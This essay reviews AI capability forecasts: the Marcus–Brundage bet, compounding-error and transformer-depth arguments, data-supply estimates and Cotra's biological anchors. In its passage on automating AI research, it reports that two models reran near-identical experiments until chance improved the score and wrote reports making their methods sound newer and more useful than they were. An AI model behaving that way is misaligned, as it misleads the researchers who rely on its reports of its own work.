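Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. The books, screenplays and discoveries have to come with little or no human involvement. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task as done if it is feasible at modest cost even though nobody has bothered to do it. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is 10/11, or about 91%. (Marcus says that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and not any lack of his own.)

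Forecasters on Metaculus thought Brundage had offered far too much. In January 2025, they gave him a 17% chance of winning on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of an earlier set of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. They evidently expected AI to achieve many of the tasks, but not eight of these ten so soon.

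At the end of 2025, Marcus thought that no system had solved more than four, and perhaps none. The judges had not ruled on any by December 2026, but the evidence on some had changed a lot.

The bet's video game condition looks close to being met. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 results, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. On proofs, Willison (2026) describes ten new results from an OpenAI model, published with versions in the proof-checking language Lean. The bet's requirement is slightly different, since a model must convert 20 existing papers from different areas of mathematics with no failures. On discoveries, Faisal notes that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. The judges would have to decide whether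 mathematics counts as science under the bet and how much of the work Alpöge did.

Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win, and only seven of them are easier than the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. He therefore needs at least one of those three, and if he gets just one, he needs all seven easier tasks, including the code without bugs and the obituaries without invented facts. His chances now look better than 17%, but 91% seems too high.

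The bet is about which tasks AI can do, and any kind of AI system counts, so Marcus could lose it and still be right that scaling alone was not enough.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus says this last point was his claim all along. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months … have vindicated "Deep learning is hitting a wall"*, from early 2025, he writes that his 2022 essay was about pure scaling, meaning more data and computing power for the same kind of language model. He had argued that this would not lead to AGI and that the field would need new techniques. By his account, GPT-4 was one more huge leap, but pure scaling then disappointed and companies turned to reasoning models, which improved mainly at things like coding and mathematics.

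Marcus also claims credit for the remedy his 2022 essay recommended, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly with fixed rules that checked its answers. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) adds that leading models do better on hard problems when they can write a program and run it in a code interpreter, which is a symbolic system. By the end of 2025, Marcus thought the field had come to agree with him. *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* cites doubts that prominent researchers were expressing at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

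Much of this matches what he wrote. The 2022 essay questioned whether scaling would be enough, and the 2018 essay proposed supplementing deep learning, not abandoning it. OpenAI's later figures also support him, since o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at about the same loss. Nobody knows what a vastly larger GPT-4 could have done without reinforcement learning, because companies changed the method before anyone tested this.

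The reply is less convincing on timing. Readers of an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* would have expected progress to slow. Instead GPT-4 came out a year later, and capability measures began to rise faster in 2024. OpenAI's loss trend did eventually break, as Marcus had warned such trends might, but it broke towards faster progress. In 2024 he conceded that he would soften the title slightly. A year later he wrote that he had been agnostic about how many leaps remained, which means his forecast gave no guidance about the year ahead. He also admitted that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, might work.

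"Neurosymbolic" also has to be defined very broadly to cover these systems. Fixed rules graded R1's answers during training, but R1 does not use them when it answers a user. By that standard, the 2012 ImageNet network was also neurosymbolic, because a fixed rule compared its guesses with the correct labels. The code interpreter is a much better example, because an ordinary program carries out the calculation. But the network still has to interpret the problem, choose a method and write the program, which are abstract and logical tasks of the sort he doubted in his essays that networks could do.

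Marcus was right that symbols would be useful and that bigger language models would not be enough. He seems to have been wrong about how AI systems would come to use symbols. He expected researchers to build symbolic machinery into the systems, but companies mostly trained networks to use symbolic tools.

### Unreliable work and new ideas

Marcus's most successful forecast was that AI systems would stay unreliable. He said repeatedly that even with more data they would have trouble with reasoning, unfamiliar cases and hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on real work from Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

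Marcus's forecast of continued unreliability is easy to satisfy, though, because it specifies no task or error rate. METR's 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes in August 2025 to three hours in April 2026. If success rates decline with task length as they did for GPT-5, the failure rate on 25-minute tasks would have fallen from 20% to about 5% in those eight months. People then give the agents longer tasks, at which they fail as often as before, so his forecast and an extrapolation of the horizon can both be correct.

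Marcus also publishes predictions each year. He counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, including that AGI would not arrive, that hallucinations would persist and that agents would be unreliable. He scored the predictions himself, and there is no agreed threshold for calling an agent reliable. Some of his opponents did badly that year. Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that an outside review, *2025 in AI predictions*, rated mostly false. For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, that home robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would increase. He expected to do less well than in 2025 because the field had become more open to new ideas.

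Critics now most often say that AI models lack the ability to produce new ideas. ARC Prize plans to launch its next test in early 2027. The test is aimed at what ARC Prize, according to Faisal, calls the "invention gap." Epoch AI has already tried to measure something similar. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The two models had not seen the paper describing it and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to come up with ideas, run experiments and refine the results.

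GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved essentially no gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that made their methods sound newer and more useful than they were. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the paper but still didn't fully match its results, which suggests that carrying out an idea was difficult, as well as having one.

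This is a single, demanding task. The human method was good enough to publish, and presumably most human attempts at a new training method are not. A general inability to produce anything new would also be hard to reconcile with the ten mathematical results that OpenAI's model produced. A more likely explanation is the difference in feedback, since a proof is either valid or not, while a training experiment is slow, expensive and noisy. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which presents two case studies in which agents fell short, makes the related point that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

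The gap should narrow as companies find ways to train models on slower and messier tasks if feedback is the problem, but it should persist through several more generations of models if networks can't invent. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test, and they say recent models already do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

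## Calculated limits: compounding errors, network depth and the supply of text

Some critics calculate a limit on AI from stated premises, such as the chance that a long answer contains no mistakes or the year in which training text will run out. Such arguments are easier to check than the claim that networks cannot understand. But a calculation applies only to systems that meet its premises, so a forecast based on it also assumes that people will keep building such systems. Even when a theorem is correct, the forecast can fail because engineers change the system that the theorem describes.

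### Compounding errors

Language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time and choose each one from the text so far, including their own earlier output. In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that this makes long answers hopeless. A Japanese page that reproduces his posts, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, gives the derivation. Let e be the probability that a token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

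(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, (1 − e)^n is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. LeCun wrote that training could reduce e but not eliminate the problem, so models would have to stop being autoregressive. In January 2025 he predicted that the current kind of language model would last another three to five years.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The result changes greatly if any of the three assumptions fails.

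| Errors at a rate of 1% per token | Chance that a 1,000-token answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent and permanent | 0.004% |
| Independent, but only 90 of the tokens matter | 40% |
| All concentrated in one answer out of ten | 90% |
| Independent, with a 10% chance of recovery at each later token | 91% |

The second row follows *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which argues that an answer depends on decisions made at only 5–10% of its tokens. The paper does not fit its model to data. The last row counts an answer as right if the language model is on track when it finishes, which is what matters in a proof or program that it can correct as it goes.

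The third row shows that clustered errors help. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) claims the opposite, that the formula is an upper bound because one error can make the next more likely. That seems wrong for a task that allows no errors. An attempt fails at its first error, so later errors in the same attempt do no further harm, and for a given average error rate they leave fewer errors to spoil other attempts.

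### Measured performance on long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether e stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best model made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

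The error rate also rose as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, most models made more mistakes afterwards, possibly because training had taught them to continue a text the way it began. So without a chain of thought, these models did even worse than a constant e would predict. The planted errors did not affect reasoning models from the same family.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held, GPT-5's error rate would have been about 0.01% per addition, and each addition may take many tokens. At an error rate of 1% per addition, its chance of getting all 2,176 right would have been about one in three billion.

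The same formula can support optimism. Success falls to 50% at a length of ln 0.5/ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.69/e, so raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% extends that length from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues point out that a benchmark of short questions would show diminishing returns while the length of feasible tasks grew exponentially.

A similar formula also fits METR's measurements of agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This fitted about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-day tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-day tasks. It also puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon,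 compared with the 25% METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's risk of failure per minute declined over a task. If so, models succeed at very long tasks more often than Ord's hypothesis predicted.

Ord may have conceded too much. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that METR's curves aren't enough to determine whether the risk of failure falls during a task. If some tasks are easy for their length and others are hard, successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones, and the curve flattens even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task, which are more informative, gave no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model and suggested a rising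 risk for five leading models in METR's original data. That result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and the time humans take may be a loose measure of difficulty.

Errors do compound, at least when they are permanent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), an analysis of 10,664 runs, found that the success rate fell geometrically with task length. It fell most steeply on a cipher task in which one misapplied edit ruins every later step.

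But LeCun's forecast also depended on e levelling off while it was still high enough to spoil useful work, and on models staying bad at recovering from errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found the later one markedly better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. In Ord's original model, a horizon that doubles every seven months means the failure rate halves every seven months.

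LeCun had allowed that training could reduce e, and no model has reduced it to zero. But he was still calling these models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and nothing in the formula implies that e will stop falling at any particular level. His three-to-five-year forecast has until January 2030 to come true. At the end of 2026, language models were still the leading systems.

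### What a network can compute in one pass

A second calculation concerns how many steps a network can perform in sequence. A transformer processes all its input tokens at once, layer by layer, and it has the same number of layers however long the input is. A longer input therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the task is to work out the final order from a written list of swaps. A person updates the order after each swap, so a list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 steps. A network with 100 layers has to combine many swaps at once. That may be possible for 1,000 swaps, but the network still has only 100 layers however long the list gets.

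Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that if a transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates can do anything the transformer can do in one pass. Each threshold gate checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ excludes the cup problem, solving systems of linear equations, and determining whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets.

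The proof applied to every transformer of this kind, regardless of its training or the number of weights in each layer. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design parallel enough to train at huge scale would have a similar limit, which they called a potential weakness of the scaling paradigm. They noted that the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a real network might solve every case anyone gives it. They also noted that it doesn't cover a model that reads its own previous output.

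A chain of thought is that kind of output. Each token the model writes goes back into the first layer and passes through all the layers again. If a 100-layer network writes 1,000 tokens, the last one can depend on up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so each step needs only the latest order and the next swap.

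Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps with an input of n tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory; still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that takes a fixed amount of memory and one pass through the input, such as the cups |
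| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

(The second and third rows also rest on unproved but widely held beliefs about complexity.) *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar result by a different method, showing that a transformer that writes T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates. These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could do. They don't show that training will find that setting, or that the model will carry out thousands of steps without an error.

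The 2022 theorem still holds. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought within TC⁰. The assumption that failed was that the model answers immediately. Researchers had begun prompting models for intermediate steps before the theorem appeared, so a forecaster could have known about this way around the limit without foreseeing an invention.

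LeCun based a forecast on a version of this argument. In the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said that language models reason in a primitive way because they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, whether the question is easy or impossible. He expected that within a few years many systems would plan an answer before giving it, but that their design would be "extremely different" from autoregressive language models. He was right about the planning. OpenAI released o1 six months later, and it spends more computation on harder questions by writing more tokens. He was wrong about the design, since DeepSeek's R1, whose design is public, does the same and is an autoregressive transformer.

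### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers looked for these limits by experiment in two much-discussed papers. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and finding the largest possible sum from a list without using neighbouring numbers. They could make each task longer without adding a new kind of step. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. After extra training, GPT-3 did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it was trained on but badly on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

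Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of worked solutions they had seen rather than learning a general procedure. They also proved, on assumptions similar to LeCun's, that the probability of an error approaches 1 exponentially as problems grow.

The depth theorem can't explain the multiplication results, because multiplication is in TC⁰ and a transformer could in principle do it in one pass. The failure came from what the models had learned, which later training changed. In September 2024 the researcher Yuntian Deng found that o1 could multiply nine-digit numbers with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits.

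Apple researchers made a similar case against reasoning models in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

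The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A small, steady error rate per move can therefore make accuracy seem to collapse suddenly as disks are added.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 1% error per move | Perfect solutions at 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
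| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically none | practically none |

This is why Sinha and colleagues think the Apple team mistook errors in execution for an inability to reason. The models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves before making an error. Alex Lawsen, in a reply written with Claude, pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. Lawsen also noted that models could write a short program that produced all the Hanoi moves.

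In the Apple paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost perfectly but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Execution errors alone don't explain this difference. Hanoi solutions are common on the internet and solutions to that version of river crossing are rare, so familiarity probably mattered, as Dziri and colleagues would have predicted.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed another explanation for failures on long, repetitive tasks. They proposed that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant tokens accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula keeps accuracy near 100% up to a certain length before it falls, whereas (1 − e)^n starts falling at once. They tested three reasoning models on eight tasks, including Hanoi and a long chain of multiplications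 and additions, using about 200,000 prompts. Their formula usually fitted the results well, though it failed completely in one case, while (1 − e)^n fitted poorly. A smooth curve is some evidence against a point at which reasoning breaks down, but it still predicts failure on long enough tasks.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided the problem by changing the system, and solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a language model chose one move and received only the information needed for it. The system kept sampling answers until one led every other by k votes, and it discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting.

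If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the error rate per move drops from one in a hundred to about one in 96 million, and the chance of getting through all the moves rises from almost zero to about 99%. Voting works only if different samples make different mistakes. LeCun's formula relies on the same independence when it gives one long answer such a low chance of being correct.

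The researchers decided in advance how to divide the task, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi and hard for most projects, so the result doesn't show that a model can manage a million steps alone. But they used fairly small models without reasoning training, so the extra reliability came from the system around the model, and a forecast based on the model's own error rate would not have predicted it.

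### When the text runs out

Predictions of a data shortage start from a stock and a growth rate. If the usable stock of text is S tokens, the largest training set has D tokens and training sets grow by a factor g each year, the stock lasts

ln(S/D) / ln g years

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that language models would use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text some time between 2030 and 2050. This forecast is a hybrid because it extrapolates a trend but also assumes that progress depends on the supply of text.

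Villalobos and colleagues revised the estimate in June 2024. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages worked about as well as the sources once considered high-quality, and that models could be trained on the same text several times with little loss. The new estimate of the stock was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

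Meta had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens that spring. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens in 3.4 years, in late 2027. Because growth is exponential, a large error in the estimated stock would shift the date only modestly. Ten times as much text would delay it by 2.6 years.

Under DeepMind's scaling law, if the supply of text stopped growing, bigger models would reduce only the part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters. However large the model became, its loss would stay at least 0.08 above the floor with 15 trillion tokens of text, and at least 0.04 above it with 300 trillion. Companies could keep spending more on computing, but the resulting improvement in loss would shrink towards zero.

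### The plateau reports of 2024

In November 2024, news reports suggested that returns from scaling were already shrinking. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by posting that there was no wall. In December, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet.

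Gary Marcus saw the reports as vindication and told the journalist Leah Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that companies doing big training runs were not getting the results they expected. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, judged it only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. GPT-4.5 ranks somewhat higher on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, roughly halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a reasoning model released six months later.

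The way past the plateau was already public by the time of the reports, because OpenAI had introduced o1 in September. As Carlini describes, DeepSeek made R1 by having its ordinary model, V3, attempt hard problems and applying reinforcement learning to the attempts. The model wrote its own training text, and a checker added new information by marking which attempts had worked. One problem with a known answer can produce thousands of useful attempts, so the supply of training text no longer depends on how much people have written.

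It was less clear whether generated text could also replace human text in pre-training. In July 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare information and degenerate. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this did not happen if the original human text stayed in the training data. In practice companies also filter the text they generate. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times the total for Llama 3 a year earlier. The data included textbooks, questions and code that Alibaba's earlier models had written.

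In March 2025, Carlini said he would become much more sceptical of rapid progress if nobody showed within a year or two how to train new language models on the output of existing ones. R1 had arguably passed this test already, and Qwen3 passed it a month later. Carlini still expected some fundamental obstacle to stop exponential improvement, but admitted he had no idea what it would be. He had once been fairly sure that predicting the next token could not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs.

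The plateau reports described pre-training fairly well, since OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat until 2026. They were badly wrong as a forecast of what AI would be able to do, because task scores and time horizons rose faster after 2024 than before. If OpenAI's trouble scaling up its training was the main cause of the plateau, as gw suggested, a shortage of text may have played no part in it.

The date that the 2022 estimate gave for running out of high-quality text passed without any visible effect, mainly because the estimate defined usable text too narrowly. It is too early to score the 2024 estimate because its range runs to 2032. Leading companies no longer publish how much human text they use, so outsiders may not be able to tell when the supply runs out.

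## Forecasts built on a causal model of AI development

A forecaster can extend the trend in METR's time horizon to any year, but the trend doesn't show how long a horizon AI needs before it can take over research or transform the economy. Some forecasters use a causal model to address this. They estimate the inputs to AI development, extrapolate each one separately, and then apply a theory of what the inputs will produce.

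The usual inputs are spending, hardware and software. Multiplied together they give effective compute, the central quantity in Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy:

effective compute = dollars spent × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the computing needed to reach a given training result has fallen since a base year. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, reaching F times the effective compute of today's largest training run takes ln F / ln g years. Forecasters extrapolate g from past trends and take F from the theory.

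### Biological anchors

Forecasters have long used estimates of how many operations a brain performs per second to predict when human-level AI will arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, predicted it for the late 2020s.

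Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) instead estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Training a system takes far more computing than running it. There is no obvious way to count the computing that "trained" the human brain, so Cotra made six estimates, called anchors, and weighted them. The figures below come from Epoch AI's summary.

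| Anchor | What it assumes | Calculations needed (central estimate) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
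| Long horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Far more than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

Cotra gave the three horizon anchors most of the weight in her forecast. As Scott Alexander explained in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she assumed that a brain-like system would perform about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. At ten calculations per parameter, it would have 10¹⁵ parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Scaling laws then gave the number of training examples it would need. The last input was how long each example lasts, which Cotra considered the largest uncertainty in the forecast. A system trained to predict the next word gets feedback at once, but one trained to run projects may not get it for months.

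Cotra's growth rates mostly extended existing trends from 2025. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Each trend had a limit; spending, for example, could not exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

The model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median to about 2040, mainly because Cotra had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, and found progress surprisingly fast.

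### The inputs that were too low

Nobody can score the 2050 date yet, but there is now enough data to check the growth rates. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared them with Epoch AI's figures, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra had come fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, whereas it had roughly tripled every year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, this meant that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year.

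Cotra's efficiency figure was too low partly because it was set below the measured trend. The main evidence was a study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained later image-recognition networks until they matched the 2012 ImageNet winner. By 2019 this took 44 times less computing, a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had been working on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, whereas nobody could directly optimise the training of a transformative model that didn't exist yet. This mechanism-informed adjustment was sensible, but it made the estimate less accurate. Even the unadjusted trend would have been too slow. Alexander's explanation is that matching a 2012 network was an easy goal with little room left for improvement, while the most advanced systems still had plenty.

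Cotra had spent less time on this input than on any other. She had warned readers about it and expected many of them to change it.

A simplified version of the model shows how much each input matters. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations in 2020. The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, is 10¹¹ times as large. Ignoring the ceilings, these growth rates would close the gap in the following years:

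| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 2048 |
| The same, with efficiency growing at the ImageNet rate | 3.1-fold | 2042 |
| The same, with efficiency tripling every year | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
| Cotra's efficiency rate, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 2036 |
| Both of Epoch AI's figures | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

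In this version, slow growth in physical compute delays the date almost as much as slow growth in efficiency. Alexander puts most of the blame on efficiency, partly because he gives Cotra's overall growth rate as 3.6-fold a year, while the rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only 2.5. (Cotra expected spending to grow faster before 2025, which may explain some of the difference.)

Cotra also capped the total improvement in efficiency, at a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. If efficiency tripled every year, it would reach that ceiling in a little over six years. Physical compute would then have to supply the remaining factor of 10⁸, which at Cotra's rates would take until about 2050. Correcting the efficiency rate alone would therefore hardly have changed the date. The ceiling would have had to be raised as well, and it is a claim about how much improvement is possible, not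 an extrapolated trend.

Crox's recalculated date of about 2030 also depended on more than one correction. He used Davidson's model, which accounts for AI speeding up AI research and had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Using Epoch AI's growth rates brought the date forward only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from raising the estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already do.

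### Objections to the diagnosis

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that Alexander tries to fix the wrong part of Bio Anchors. It holds that people who don't understand how intelligence arises can't produce useful estimates of what it requires, and that averaging several such estimates only hides the problem. The evolution anchor is the clearest example, because nematode worms account for over 90% of it, and their nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the estimates barely change if only the most plausible anchor is kept. The paper compares this to a hypothetical economist's growth forecast that includes a chance of the Second Coming and an equal chance of an alien landing. Those might cancel out too, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

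That is a good reason to distrust the target, which no one has been able to test. But errors in the target matter less when growth is fast. A 1,000-fold error moves the date by nearly eight years at Cotra's growth rate but by only three at Epoch AI's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, criticised the anchors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, probably through some new approach that a calculation based on existing methods would miss. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the date but that no such approach has appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* counts reasoning models as one. Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. A commenter on that piece called reasoning models a one-off gain worth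 about two years of progress, since long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

Cotra's model had no separate input for the computing an AI system uses while answering. Forecasters can treat reasoning as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, but then that input also covers everything else the model leaves out, and it becomes very hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress that agree fairly closely, at three to four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and attributes much of the gain to better data rather than better algorithms.

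The inputs may not be independent either. The same Epoch AI article describes an experiment in which the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training compute grew 30-fold. If efficiency rises partly because training runs get bigger, slower growth in compute will also slow efficiency gains, and extrapolating the two separately will overstate progress.

Users can also fit a flexible model to a date they already believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has worked at OpenAI, praised Cotra's framework, comparing it to a climate model and simple trend-fitting to a series of past temperatures. He recalls putting his own numbers into the spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, the user's intuition probably comes first. Kokotajlo says working with the model changed his intuitions.

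Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the more practical criticism that Cotra had entered single values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, which made the model's final probabilities too confident. A wide range for the efficiency rate would have put more probability on early dates and shown Cotra which input needed more work.

### Spending and efficiency forecasts in 2022

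Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast two of these inputs. The participants included experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put the forecasts into a 2023 Epoch AI model that bases its target on scaling laws instead of the brain.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
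|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 23–58% | 41–70% | 62–347% |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Resulting median date for transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

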